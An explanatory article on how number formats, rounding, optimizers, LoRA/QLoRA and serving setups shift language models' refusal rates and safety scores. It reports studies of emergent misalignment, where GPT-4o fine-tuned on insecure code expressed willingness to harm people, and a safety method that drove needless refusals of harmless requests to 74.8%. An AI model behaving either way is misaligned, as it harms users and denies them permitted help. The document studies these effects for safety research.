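# How efficiency and infrastructure choices change the safety of language models

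## How models are trained and served, and where efficiency choices enter

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Training and running the network are expensive, so engineers store numbers in fewer bits, spread the work over many machines, send less data between them and answer many users at once. These efficiency choices are meant to save memory, time, money or network traffic, not to change how the model behaves.

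An efficiency choice can change a model's behavior. Safety work tries to make models refuse harmful requests, avoid stereotypes, be honest, and reason in ways people can read. These behaviors depend on the same weights and arithmetic as everything else the model does, and an error too small to hurt the model's performance on math problems may still change whether it refuses a harmful request.

### One training update

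Training repeats a short procedure, called an update, many times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), divides each update into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer step. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports that the model's main training stage ended at update 720,750.

In the forward pass, the program runs a batch of text through the network and notes the probability that the network gave to each token that really came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the batch: a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The backward pass computes the gradient, which tells for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The optimizer then moves every weight a small step the other way. In Adam, the usual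 optimizer, the step is

new weight = w − η · m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of that weight's recent gradients and v a running average of their squares. These averages, two for every weight, are the optimizer state. The ratio m/√v seldom goes far above 1, so a single step is rarely much bigger than η, and η can be as small as one millionth late in training.

Efficiency choices enter at each stage of a training step. The forward and backward passes are mostly matrix multiplications, which run faster at lower precision (fewer bits per number). They also need memory in proportion to the number of examples processed at once, so a team short of memory processes the examples in small groups, averages the gradients and updates once. The number of examples that contribute to one update is the effective batch size. In an example from Hugging Face, 128 GPUs can handle a batch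 of 1,024 sequences by taking two sequences each, four times over, while 512 GPUs can process it all at once. In principle the update is the same. Shrinking the effective batch does change the update, because fewer examples give a noisier gradient. Using an optimizer that stores less state also saves memory.

The machines must also exchange data. Each holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, so before the optimizer step they average their gradients in an operation called all-reduce. Compressing the gradients, or exchanging them less often, reduces network traffic but makes the average less exact.

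The savings are large. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, estimates a 1.5-fold gain from 8-bit arithmetic and a 1.8-fold gain from replacing the standard optimizer with a newer one, Muon. Two changes to the network's design bring the estimated total gain to about 4.2-fold.

### Number formats and rounding

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. Some bits hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and others hold the mantissa, which holds the digits. FP32 has 32 bits, 23 of them for the mantissa. FP16 and BF16 both have 16 bits. FP16 has 10 mantissa bits but cannot represent numbers above 65,504. BF16 covers the whole range of FP32 but has only 7 mantissa bits, which give it about 2.4 decimal digits of precision (*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, 2025).

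| Format | Bits | Gap between neighboring values just above 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.001 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 0.00000012 | 1.001 |
| FP16 | 16 | 0.00098 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.0078 | 1.0 |
| FP8 (the finer of two variants) | 8 | 0.125 | 1.0 |

Adding 0.001 to 1.0 in BF16 gives 1.0, because that is the closest value to 1.001 that BF16 can represent. After a thousand such additions the total is still 1.0, while the exact answer is 2.0. FP16 keeps the 0.001, with a small rounding error. Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits by rounding them to a coarse grid. INT4, for example, allows only sixteen whole numbers, which are multiplied by a scale factor shared across a block of weights.

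A training update is this kind of sum, since it adds a tiny step to a much larger weight. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, put the gap between adjacent BF16 values near a weight w at roughly |w|/128, so rounding to the nearest value discards any step smaller than about |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, adjacent values are 0.00012 apart, and about sixty steps of one millionth in the same direction would have to accumulate before the stored weight changes.

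The usual remedy is mixed precision, which means using different number formats for different parts of one computation. *Dory1.0-4B* describes a recipe that uses 4-bit numbers for the matrix multiplications, BF16 for the working weights, and FP32 for the optimizer state and a master copy of the weights. It ran about 20% faster than plain BF16. Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. It would round 1.001 up to 1.0078 about one time in eight and down to 1.0 otherwise, so the results average 1.001. In a pre-training experiment in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, stochastic rounding brought BF16 weights close to the performance of FP32 weights.

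Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In BF16, adding 0.003 to 1.0 gives 1.0, and adding 0.003 again still gives 1.0. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is 0.006, which is enough to raise 1.0 to 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, where two orders give different results in BF16 but the same result in FP32. Higher precision reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports getting 102 different totals when it added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders.

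A language model computes a huge number of such sums for every token. How a GPU splits them up depends on the chip, how many chips share the work and how much work it processes at once, so the same weights and prompt can give slightly different probabilities on two systems.

### From raw text to refusals

Pre-training applies the update to trillions of tokens of text. Developers have taken low precision furthest at this stage. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) with most of its matrix multiplications in a 4-bit format. To measure the effect, its engineers branched off at three points, switched everything to BF16 and trained for another 74 billion tokens. The training loss differed by less than 0.4% on average. This is good evidence that the 4-bit format barely affected text prediction, but it has little bearing on refusals, which a model mostly learns after pre-training.

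The later stages follow a common pattern, which *Olmo 3* (2025) documents for a family of fully open models. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, including refusals. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this stage. Reinforcement learning comes last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo data, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in that mix, supplies 10,957 of the SFT examples, or about half a percent.

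*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured unsafe answers after each of these stages on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The pre-trained Olmo 3 model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. In the ordinary chat version, the rate fell to 3.0% after SFT, rose with preference tuning and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. In the version that reasons at length before answering, it went from 8.9% after SFT to 7.6% at the end. SFT produced most of the reduction, and the later stages changed the rate by a few points in either direction. An efficiency choice that shifts a refusal rate by two points therefore has no larger an effect than ordinary decisions about training data and objectives.

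Reinforcement learning combines training and serving. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or a second model scores them, and the update makes the better ones more probable. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the answers takes over 70% of the training time. A common way to speed this up is to generate in FP8 and train in BF16. The generating program and the training program then compute different probabilities from the same weights, a gap engineers call training–inference mismatch.

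Reinforcement learning is also more sensitive to rounding errors than the earlier stages. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) suggests this is because the gradient in reinforcement learning often depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, whereas in pre-training and SFT the correct next token dominates the gradient. When the two log-probabilities are nearly equal, a small error in either can be large relative to their difference.

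### Serving the finished model

A server first processes the whole prompt and then generates the answer token by token. To avoid repeating work, it keeps a KV cache, which stores the keys and values (intermediate results of the attention layers) of all earlier tokens. Operators can make serving more efficient by quantizing the weights, rounding the cached values, and processing many users' requests in one batch. For example, the FP8 number format takes half the space of BF16, and LMSYS gives the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100 chip as 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 989 trillion in BF16.

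The serving stack consists of hardware, software, number formats and settings. One setting, temperature, controls how randomly the program picks tokens. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token.

Changing only the number format of one component can change a model's behavior. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) examined models that replace part of the KV cache with a running summary of the text so far. Qwen3.5-9B hit the length limit on 118 answers when it kept that summary in FP32, 223 in BF16, and 113 in a 16-bit format with stochastic rounding. The weights were the same in every case, and the increase in this model came more from the consistent direction of the rounding errors than from their size. The test measured the length and accuracy of reasoning, but a serving choice that makes a model reason for longer also changes the text that safety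 monitors read.

### How a refusal becomes a number

Most safety tests send a model a few hundred harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that gets an unsafe answer. The two don't have to add up to 100%, since a model can also give an evasive or garbled answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) used a typical set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, with GPT-4 judging the replies.

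A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too many requests, including harmless ones. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several safety methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. One method cut unsafe answers from 37.3% to 2.6% but raised the error rate on a test of needless refusals from 5.2% to 74.8%. Careful experiments also include a capability control, a set of ordinary questions alongside the safety prompts. If the model also gets worse at arithmetic, the change is not specific to safety.

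Some bias tests give the model an ambiguous situation, have it choose which of two people was at fault, and count how often it picks the stereotyped person. Others compare the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. These comparisons involve no refusals, and small numerical shifts directly affect the score.

There are too many answers for people to grade, so another language model usually grades them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only replies that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The result is therefore relevant to attack success rates, which count exactly those flagged replies, but it does not extend to plain refusals, which are easy to recognize.

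Rounding in the third decimal place can matter to a refusal largely because whether a model refuses depends heavily on the opening words of its reply. Qi and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of their harmful tests. When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, aligned models completed it more than half the time.

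Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer reasoning models are sensitive in the same way. Yang and colleagues forced two of them to start their reasoning with a single safety-related token such as "Safety". The share of unsafe answers fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the other.

Rounding can change which token a model picks when two candidates are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one system, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. With greedy decoding, the two texts differ from that word on. The requests at risk are the borderline ones, because when a model is nearly certain to refuse, there is no near-tie for rounding to change. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four mid-sized models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending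 on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. In one of the models, verdicts were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text and hardly changed for self-harm prompts.

### Three routes from a shortcut to a safety result

Efficiency choices made during training, such as batch size, optimizer, gradient compression and number formats, can change the learned weights. These changes stay with the model wherever it runs.

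An efficiency choice can also leave the learned weights alone and change how a server runs them. Examples include batching and rounding the KV cache. Quantizing a finished model also counts, because the model learns nothing new. Any damage these choices cause disappears when the operator goes back to the original weights and settings.

An efficiency choice can also change only a model's test score, while users get the same answers as before. When testing the model, a team may cut answers short to save time, grade them with a cheaper judge, or use a different serving stack from the one that customers use.

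If a model's refusal rate falls from 95% to 90% after a round of cost-cutting, three checks can locate the cause. If the drop disappears when people regrade the saved answers, the judge caused it. If the same weights and prompts produce the drop only on the new serving stack and not on the old one, serving caused it. If the drop persists when the old and new weights are compared on one high-precision stack, the cause is in the weights. Reinforcement learning makes these causes harder to separate because the answers that the server generates become training data, so a rounding error in serving can change the weights.

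### Identical output and a stable score

People who call a safety result reproducible may mean that a rerun gives identical output or that the score is statistically reliable, and neither implies the other.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism, where one machine returns the same result every time, from bitwise reproducibility, where different kinds of hardware produce the same result to the last bit. Ordinary software offers determinism at most. To get bitwise reproducibility, they fixed the order of every sum, the random numbers and the order of the training data, so that an outsider can replay any single training step on other hardware and compare the results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a production system with a related aim, in which a token's output stays the same to the last bit wherever the token sits in a batch.

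Deterministic serving does not make a score trustworthy, because the server repeats a refusal that happened by chance as consistently as a typical one. Larsen compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over repeated runs and found that they agreed 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many times and reporting averages with error bars, or computing in FP32 if only one greedy run is possible.

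The number of prompts also limits how precisely a refusal rate can be measured. With 330 prompts and a refusal rate of 95%, chance in the choice of prompts alone gives an uncertainty of about 2.4 percentage points either way. Comparing two systems on the same prompts is more informative because it allows a count of label flips, which are test items whose verdict changed when only the system setup did. Twelve flips toward compliance and two toward refusal lower the refusal rate by 3 points. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Seven flips in each direction would leave the refusal rate unchanged, even though fourteen requests got a different verdict.

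## Fine-tuning with limited memory: batch size, optimizers and low-rank adapters

Most people who adapt a language model download one that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning often happens on one or two GPUs, where memory is the tightest limit. The methods that save memory also change how training updates the weights.

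### The memory bill

Standard mixed-precision training with Adam needs about 16 bytes per parameter. The BF16 weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient 2, the FP32 master copy 4, and Adam's two running averages 4 each. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB, more than the 80 GB an H100 GPU usually has. Storing both averages in 8 bits cuts the total to about 10 bytes per parameter, or 70 GB.

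| Method | What it discards or approximates | Memory for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam | Nothing beyond ordinary rounding | 112 GB |
| 8-bit Adam | The precision of m and v | 70 GB |
| GaLore, rank 128 | The part of each gradient outside 128 directions | about 60 GB |
| Adafactor | All of m, and the individual entries of v | about 56 GB |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Any weight change too complex for a small adapter | about 14 GB |
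| QLoRA, rank 8 | The same, plus the precision of the original weights | about 4 GB |

These are estimates for weights, gradients and optimizer state. They assume an FP32 master copy wherever a method trains all the weights.

8-bit Adam divides the running averages m and v into blocks of a few thousand values. It keeps one scale factor per block and stores each value as one of 256 levels. At every update the program converts a block back to FP32, computes the usual Adam step and rounds only the new averages back to 8 bits.

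Adafactor saves memory by summarizing v. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, Adam keeps 16.8 million values of v. Adafactor keeps one average per row and one per column, 8,192 numbers in all, and estimates the rest:

v in row i, column j ≈ (average of row i) × (average of column j) / (average of the whole matrix)

A weight with unusually large gradients therefore gets a poor estimate and a step of the wrong size. Adafactor also usually omits m.

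GaLore computes the full gradient of a weight matrix but keeps only its projection onto a small number of directions, for example 128 out of 4,096. Adam then keeps its averages only for those directions. GaLore expands the resulting step to full size and applies it to all the weights, but each update omits the part of the gradient outside the chosen directions. Because GaLore chooses new directions every few hundred updates, the weights can still change in many ways over a long run.

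LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

adapted weights = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here r is the rank and α is a fixed scale. At rank 8, the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers, 0.4% of the original count, and only those need gradients and optimizer state. The total change to each matrix has rank at most 8, however long training runs. QLoRA also stores the frozen W in 4 bits and converts each layer back to BF16 whenever it computes with it, so the adapter is trained on top of rounded weights.

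None of these methods removes the need to store activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. Even LoRA needs them, because gradients must pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapters. Each extra example in a batch adds more activations, so a team with little memory left still has to use small batches.

Gradient accumulation keeps the effective batch large by combining several small groups of examples into one update. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which trained models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, processed 4 examples at a time and updated after 32 such groups, for an effective batch size of 128. The drawback is that the model gets one update where training on the small batches directly would give it 32, so it usually needs more passes through the data or a higher learning rate.

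### What training settings do to refusals

Earlier studies had found that models refuse harmful requests less often after fine-tuning on harmless examples. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, asked how much of this loss comes from poor training settings. They started from the settings of one earlier study, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 8 examples on each of two GPUs. The two GPUs had 96 GB in total, less than the 112 GB that the standard recipe needs for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the runs at that size must also have saved memory somehow.

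Kim and colleagues mainly tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, along with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Phi-3. The harmless datasets were Dolly (14,400 everyday instructions and answers), Alpaca (49,800) and samples from ORCA. After training, each model received 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. A program counted a reply as safe if it contained any phrase from a list of typical refusals, and GPT-4o separately rated replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which scores instruction following from 1 to 10.

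| Data | Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success rate, by keywords | GPT-4o harm rating | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default settings | 15.96% | 1.594 | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Best settings found | 4.62% | 1.338 | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Parameter averaging | 2.70% | 1.024 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Default settings | 18.46% | 1.634 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best settings found | 8.08% | 1.340 | 4.67 |
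| Alpaca | Parameter averaging | 3.08% | 1.052 | 5.38 |

On Dolly, better settings reduced the number of successful attacks from 83 to 24 out of 520 (4.62%). Larger batches, lower learning rates and more gradient accumulation each helped, with more training passes to make up for slower learning. Accumulation also enlarges the effective batch, so the batch and accumulation results support the same conclusion. The 4.62% comes from the best combination in a search, so it doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, and choosing the best of many runs probably makes the rate look slightly lower than it is.

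The effect was larger in other models. With Dolly, tuning the settings cut attack success from 63.46% to 13.27% in the Qwen model and from 49.04% to 18.27% in Phi-3. However, the Llama model's score on harmless prompts that look suspicious fell from 80.48% to 74.76%, so part of its improved safety may be general caution.

The choice of data had an even larger effect than the settings. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on ORCA, attack success was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19%, or one reply, with 50,000. MT-Bench scores were at least as good as with Dolly. ORCA resembled a safety dataset more than Dolly and Alpaca did, but the similarity was only 0.013 on a scale that runs to 1, which the researchers considered too low to explain the result. Measuring refusals only after training on ORCA would have missed the problem with small batches.

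The averaging method keeps a second set of weights and updates it after every training step:

new average = η · old average + (1 − η) · current weights

The average starts at the original model, and the final model uses the averaged weights. With η at 0.25, attack success on Dolly fell to 2.70%. With η at 0.01 it was 10.19%, and at 0.4 it was zero, but the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29. (The paper's description of its setup gives η as 0.1, while the comparison of different values attributes the 2.70% to 0.25.)

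Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit to the average retaining the original model's safety. But under the formula as printed, with η = 0.25, the original weights make up 25% of the average after one update and only about 0.1% after five. Either the program did something more than the formula, or the benefit has another cause. A separate experiment supports the general idea better, because blending the fine-tuned weights directly with the original ones also lowered attack success. Averaging also requires storing an extra copy of the model's 7 billion weights, which takes 14 GB in BF16 or 28 GB in FP32.

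The keyword scoring makes the exact percentages less reliable. The list includes "illegal", "As an" and even "Hello!", so a reply that gives full instructions and adds that the act is illegal counts as safe. Safe replies can also count as unsafe, such as the paper's example that begins "You can't create and distribute fake news" and contains no phrase on the list. GPT-4o's ratings for Dolly and Alpaca fell along with the keyword rates, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be an artifact. The ORCA figures rely on keyword scores alone. OpenAI's chat models wrote ORCA's answers, and a model trained on them may have picked up stock phrases that are on the list.

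All of these models are small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to models a hundred times larger.

### Better settings or less learning

Low learning rates and large batches may protect refusals only because the model learns less from the new data. Kim and colleagues answer that usefulness held up, but they measured it with MT-Bench, which tests a skill the chat model had before fine-tuning. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an MT-Bench score of 6.65 for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, well above every fine-tuned score in the table, although the two teams may have scored replies differently. A model that hardly changed could therefore do well on both safety and MT-Bench. A more convincing test would compare refusals between models trained to the same loss on the new data.

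In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, though with harmful data. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior also makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. In the original 2025 example, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then expressed a willingness to harm people when answering unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice. They varied the learning schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes during training. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

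They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. Such a pair would mean that a schedule had let the model learn the task with less harm. On 320 questions about harmful behavior, the largest advantage in alignment score was about 2 points out of 100. It had been 16 to 17 points on only 24 questions, so most of that advantage was noise. Alignment scores mostly rose and fell with training loss, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 on the larger set.

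This makes it more plausible that Kim and colleagues' settings worked by limiting how much the model learned, but it doesn't prove it, because the schedule experiment used one model, one dataset and only LoRA, and didn't vary batch size or optimizer. The comparison also depends on the data, since learning harmful examples well partly conflicts with staying safe, whereas nothing in Dolly requires a model to stop refusing.

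Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it easier to teach models the fine-tuning task without making them misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and tested both coding behavior and alignment. Only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. In 5 of the 7 runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned about the task. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

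The two findings can both be true, since a model may master a task while its training loss is still falling. Schreiber and Goldstein held task skill roughly constant, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared runs by loss. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the main test, and no early stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance.

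A mathematical account by Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, suggests why harmless training could cause damage that starts slowly and then speeds up. They assume that a safety behavior depends on a small number of directions in the space of weights, and that a shift along these directions does damage in proportion to its square. Harmless training at first moves the weights in other directions. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and this gradually bends the path toward the sensitive directions. The shift along them then grows with the square of training time t, which gives:

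safety loss grows at least as fast as λ · γ² · t⁴

Here λ measures how sensitive the safety behavior is, and γ measures how strongly the path bends. In this early phase, doubling the training time multiplies the bound by 16.

Time t in this theory is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. Stopping early and lowering the learning rate both reduce it, in line with Schreiber and Goldstein's results. The theory explains Kim and colleagues' experiments less well. Those experiments offset lower learning rates with longer training, which leaves t about the same, yet in one such test attack success still fell from 15.56% to 8.56%. The theory describes smooth gradient descent, without the noise of small batches or Adam's scaling of each step, and either could account for the drop.

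### Switching optimizers

A team can also save memory by fine-tuning with a different optimizer from the one used in pre-training. Most open models were pre-trained with Adam, which keeps two running averages per weight. Muon, for example, keeps only one, which saves about 4 of the 16 bytes per weight.

Liu, Wang and Zhang reported in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (May 2026) that models forget more when fine-tuned with a different optimizer from the one used in pre-training. They pre-trained GPT-2-small, a very small language model, once with AdamW (a common version of Adam) and once with Muon. They then fine-tuned both versions with each optimizer on math, general instructions and code. They measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting its original pre-training text. At any given level of success on the new task, the model forgot least when both stages used the same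 optimizer. Llama-2-7B, pre-trained with AdamW, showed the same pattern when fine-tuned on math.

Their explanation is that each optimizer gives a model a different structure, and that fine-tuning suited to that structure disrupts less of what the model has learned. Adam-trained models have sparser activations, with more of the signal in a few values, while Muon-trained models spread it more evenly. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, an ICML 2026 paper, also found that using a different optimizer for fine-tuning than for pretraining disrupts earlier learning, and that stronger updates disrupt it more. LoRA, which limits those updates, narrowed the gap between Muon and Adam.

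These experiments measured forgetting but did not test safety. Refusals are also learned, so a model might forget them in the same way. But models learn most of their refusals after pre-training, and the optimizer used in that later stage may matter more for them. Experimenters could check this with little extra work by adding a few hundred harmful requests to the tests they run after fine-tuning.

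### Which memory savers have had a safety test

Researchers have measured refusals or harmful answers after fine-tuning with LoRA and QLoRA. The closest published test for 8-bit Adam concerns unlearning, in which training removes specific knowledge from a model. There appears to be no published test of how Adafactor or GaLore affects refusals.

In the unlearning test, *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to forget news articles or the text of Harry Potter, using ordinary Adam, 8-bit Adam and a 1-bit version that keeps only the sign of each step. The three optimizers did about equally well at first. After the finished models were rounded to 4 bits, more of the forgotten text came back in those trained with ordinary Adam than in those trained with compressed versions such as 1-bit Adam. Lang and colleagues suggest that training with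 coarser steps leads to weights that tolerate later disturbance better. This is mildly reassuring about 8-bit Adam, but the experiment trained the desired change directly, whereas fine-tuning on Dolly may weaken refusals as a side effect. A method that makes new changes durable could make that damage durable too.

There is direct safety evidence for a more radical memory saver, zeroth-order optimization, which skips the backward pass altogether. The program shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction v, measures the loss, shifts them the opposite way and measures again:

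estimated gradient = [loss(weights + βv) − loss(weights − βv)] / (2β) · v

Here β sets the size of the shift. Zeroth-order training has no backward pass, so the program doesn't need to save activations for one. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 ordinary steps of safety training and then a short zeroth-order stage. Peak memory use was 80 GB in the first stage and 26 GB in the zeroth-order stage.

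The extra stage hardly changed the model's attack success rate under normal conditions, which went from 6.7% to 7.0% on one test. It helped when Liu, Wu and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. Attack success was then 12.3% with the extra stage and 14.7% without it, or 17.7% and 25.0% according to a second judge. Under other disturbances, most differences were a percentage point or two, small enough to be due to chance. The researchers used the method to strengthen safety training and concluded that it converges too slowly to replace ordinary training. They didn't test whether a model still refuses harmful requests after someone uses the method to fine-tune it on ordinary data.

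LoRA may damage safety less than full fine-tuning with default settings, but more than no fine-tuning at all. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with LoRA, attack success was 3.72%, compared with 15.96% for full fine-tuning with default settings. Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 0.3% in the original Llama model. *SaLoRA* (2025) found that LoRA and two of its variants weakened safety in every model tested, even when the data contained nothing harmful.

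Much of LoRA's advantage may come from the full fine-tuning settings it is compared with. Kim and colleagues' best full fine-tuning run reached 4.62%, close to LoRA's 3.72%. Similarly, after trying a range of learning rates, Liu, Wang and Zhang could find, for any LoRA run, a full fine-tuning run that learned as much and forgot less.

Using a low rank also does not protect a model against harmful data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 72% to 79% of the time after LoRA training on harmful examples. A small adapter can also add refusals. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that LoRA training on refusals improved safety with almost no loss of general performance, and *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) argues that it avoids the loss of ability that updating all the weights in safety training can cause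 in reasoning models.

QLoRA has the most alarming results. When Chen and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 42.3%. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, it rose from 9.2% to 39.4%. The Llama model's MT-Bench score fell only from 6.65 to 6.40, so a team that checked only usefulness would have noticed little. Training all the weights while rounding them to 4 bits did less damage, with an attack success rate of 16.9% for Llama. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) also warns that 4-bit QLoRA can substantially degrade safety, but is summarizing earlier work.

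At 4 to 8 bits, most of this damage probably came from the fine-tuning itself, through the data, the learning rate or the adapter, rather than from rounding. When Chen and colleagues stored the frozen weights in 8 bits, which makes the rounding errors much smaller than at 4 bits, attack success was still 41.7%. If rounding were the main cause, attack success should have been far lower. Rounding does matter at 3 and 2 bits, where attack success rose to 67.3% and 82.0%. The main experiments don't include ordinary LoRA on unrounded weights with the same data and settings, which would show how much damage fine-tuning does on its own. Kim and colleagues' 3.72% can't serve as that comparison because they used different data and may have used a different learning rate.

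Chen and colleagues were able to repair the damage. Preference tuning the 4-bit QLoRA model with DPO reduced attack success to 2.4% in 3.8 GPU-hours. Their own method, which updates only the weights that matter most for safety, reached the same rate in 1.2 GPU-hours.

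## Number formats and stale data in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, rounding errors can change the training data because the model generates it, whereas they can't change the examples in a fixed fine-tuning dataset.

### Two programs, one set of weights

A reinforcement learning system usually runs two programs with the same weights. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates answers, and a training program, such as FSDP or Megatron, uses them to compute updates. The inference engine uses GPU routines built to generate many answers at once, one token at a time, while the training program processes all the tokens of the finished answers in parallel. Using one program for both would slow down generation, which already takes up most of the running time.

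Because the two programs add numbers in different orders, their rounding errors differ. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The inference engine wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights, the training program gave the highest probability after "states" to a colon and a line break. The two programs' probabilities for most of the other words were nearly the same. In training runs with a smaller model, the gap in log-probability was small on average but close to 1 for a few tokens, meaning that one program gave the token almost three times the probability that the other did.

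The gap tends to be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks, called experts. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different experts, so that the two programs effectively use different weights.

### Importance ratios

In its basic form, reinforcement learning makes each sampled answer more or less probable according to its advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected:

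update direction = average over sampled answers of [advantage · gradient of log π(answer)]

Here π is the probability that the training program computes. The formula is correct only if the answers were drawn with those same probabilities, in which case the data is on-policy. If the inference engine draws them with different probabilities μ, the data is off-policy, and some answers turn up too often and others too rarely. The importance ratio corrects for this:

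importance ratio = π(answer) / μ(answer) = product over all tokens of π(token) / μ(token)

If the inference engine gives an answer a probability of 0.2 and the training program gives it 0.1, the answer turns up twice as often as it should. Dividing the training probability by the inference probability gives a ratio of 0.5, which halves the answer's weight in the update.

The ratio is a product over tokens, so small gaps compound. Suppose the two log-probabilities differ by 0.001 on every token of a 10,000-token answer. If the differences all have the same sign, they add up to 10, and the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.001 · √10,000 = 0.1 and a ratio of about 1.1. Gao and Gao measured a larger average gap, about 0.01 per token, between the two programs while training Qwen3-1.7B. With that gap, the ratio for a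 2,000-token answer is typically about 1.6 if the signs are random, but nearly 500 million if they are all the same.

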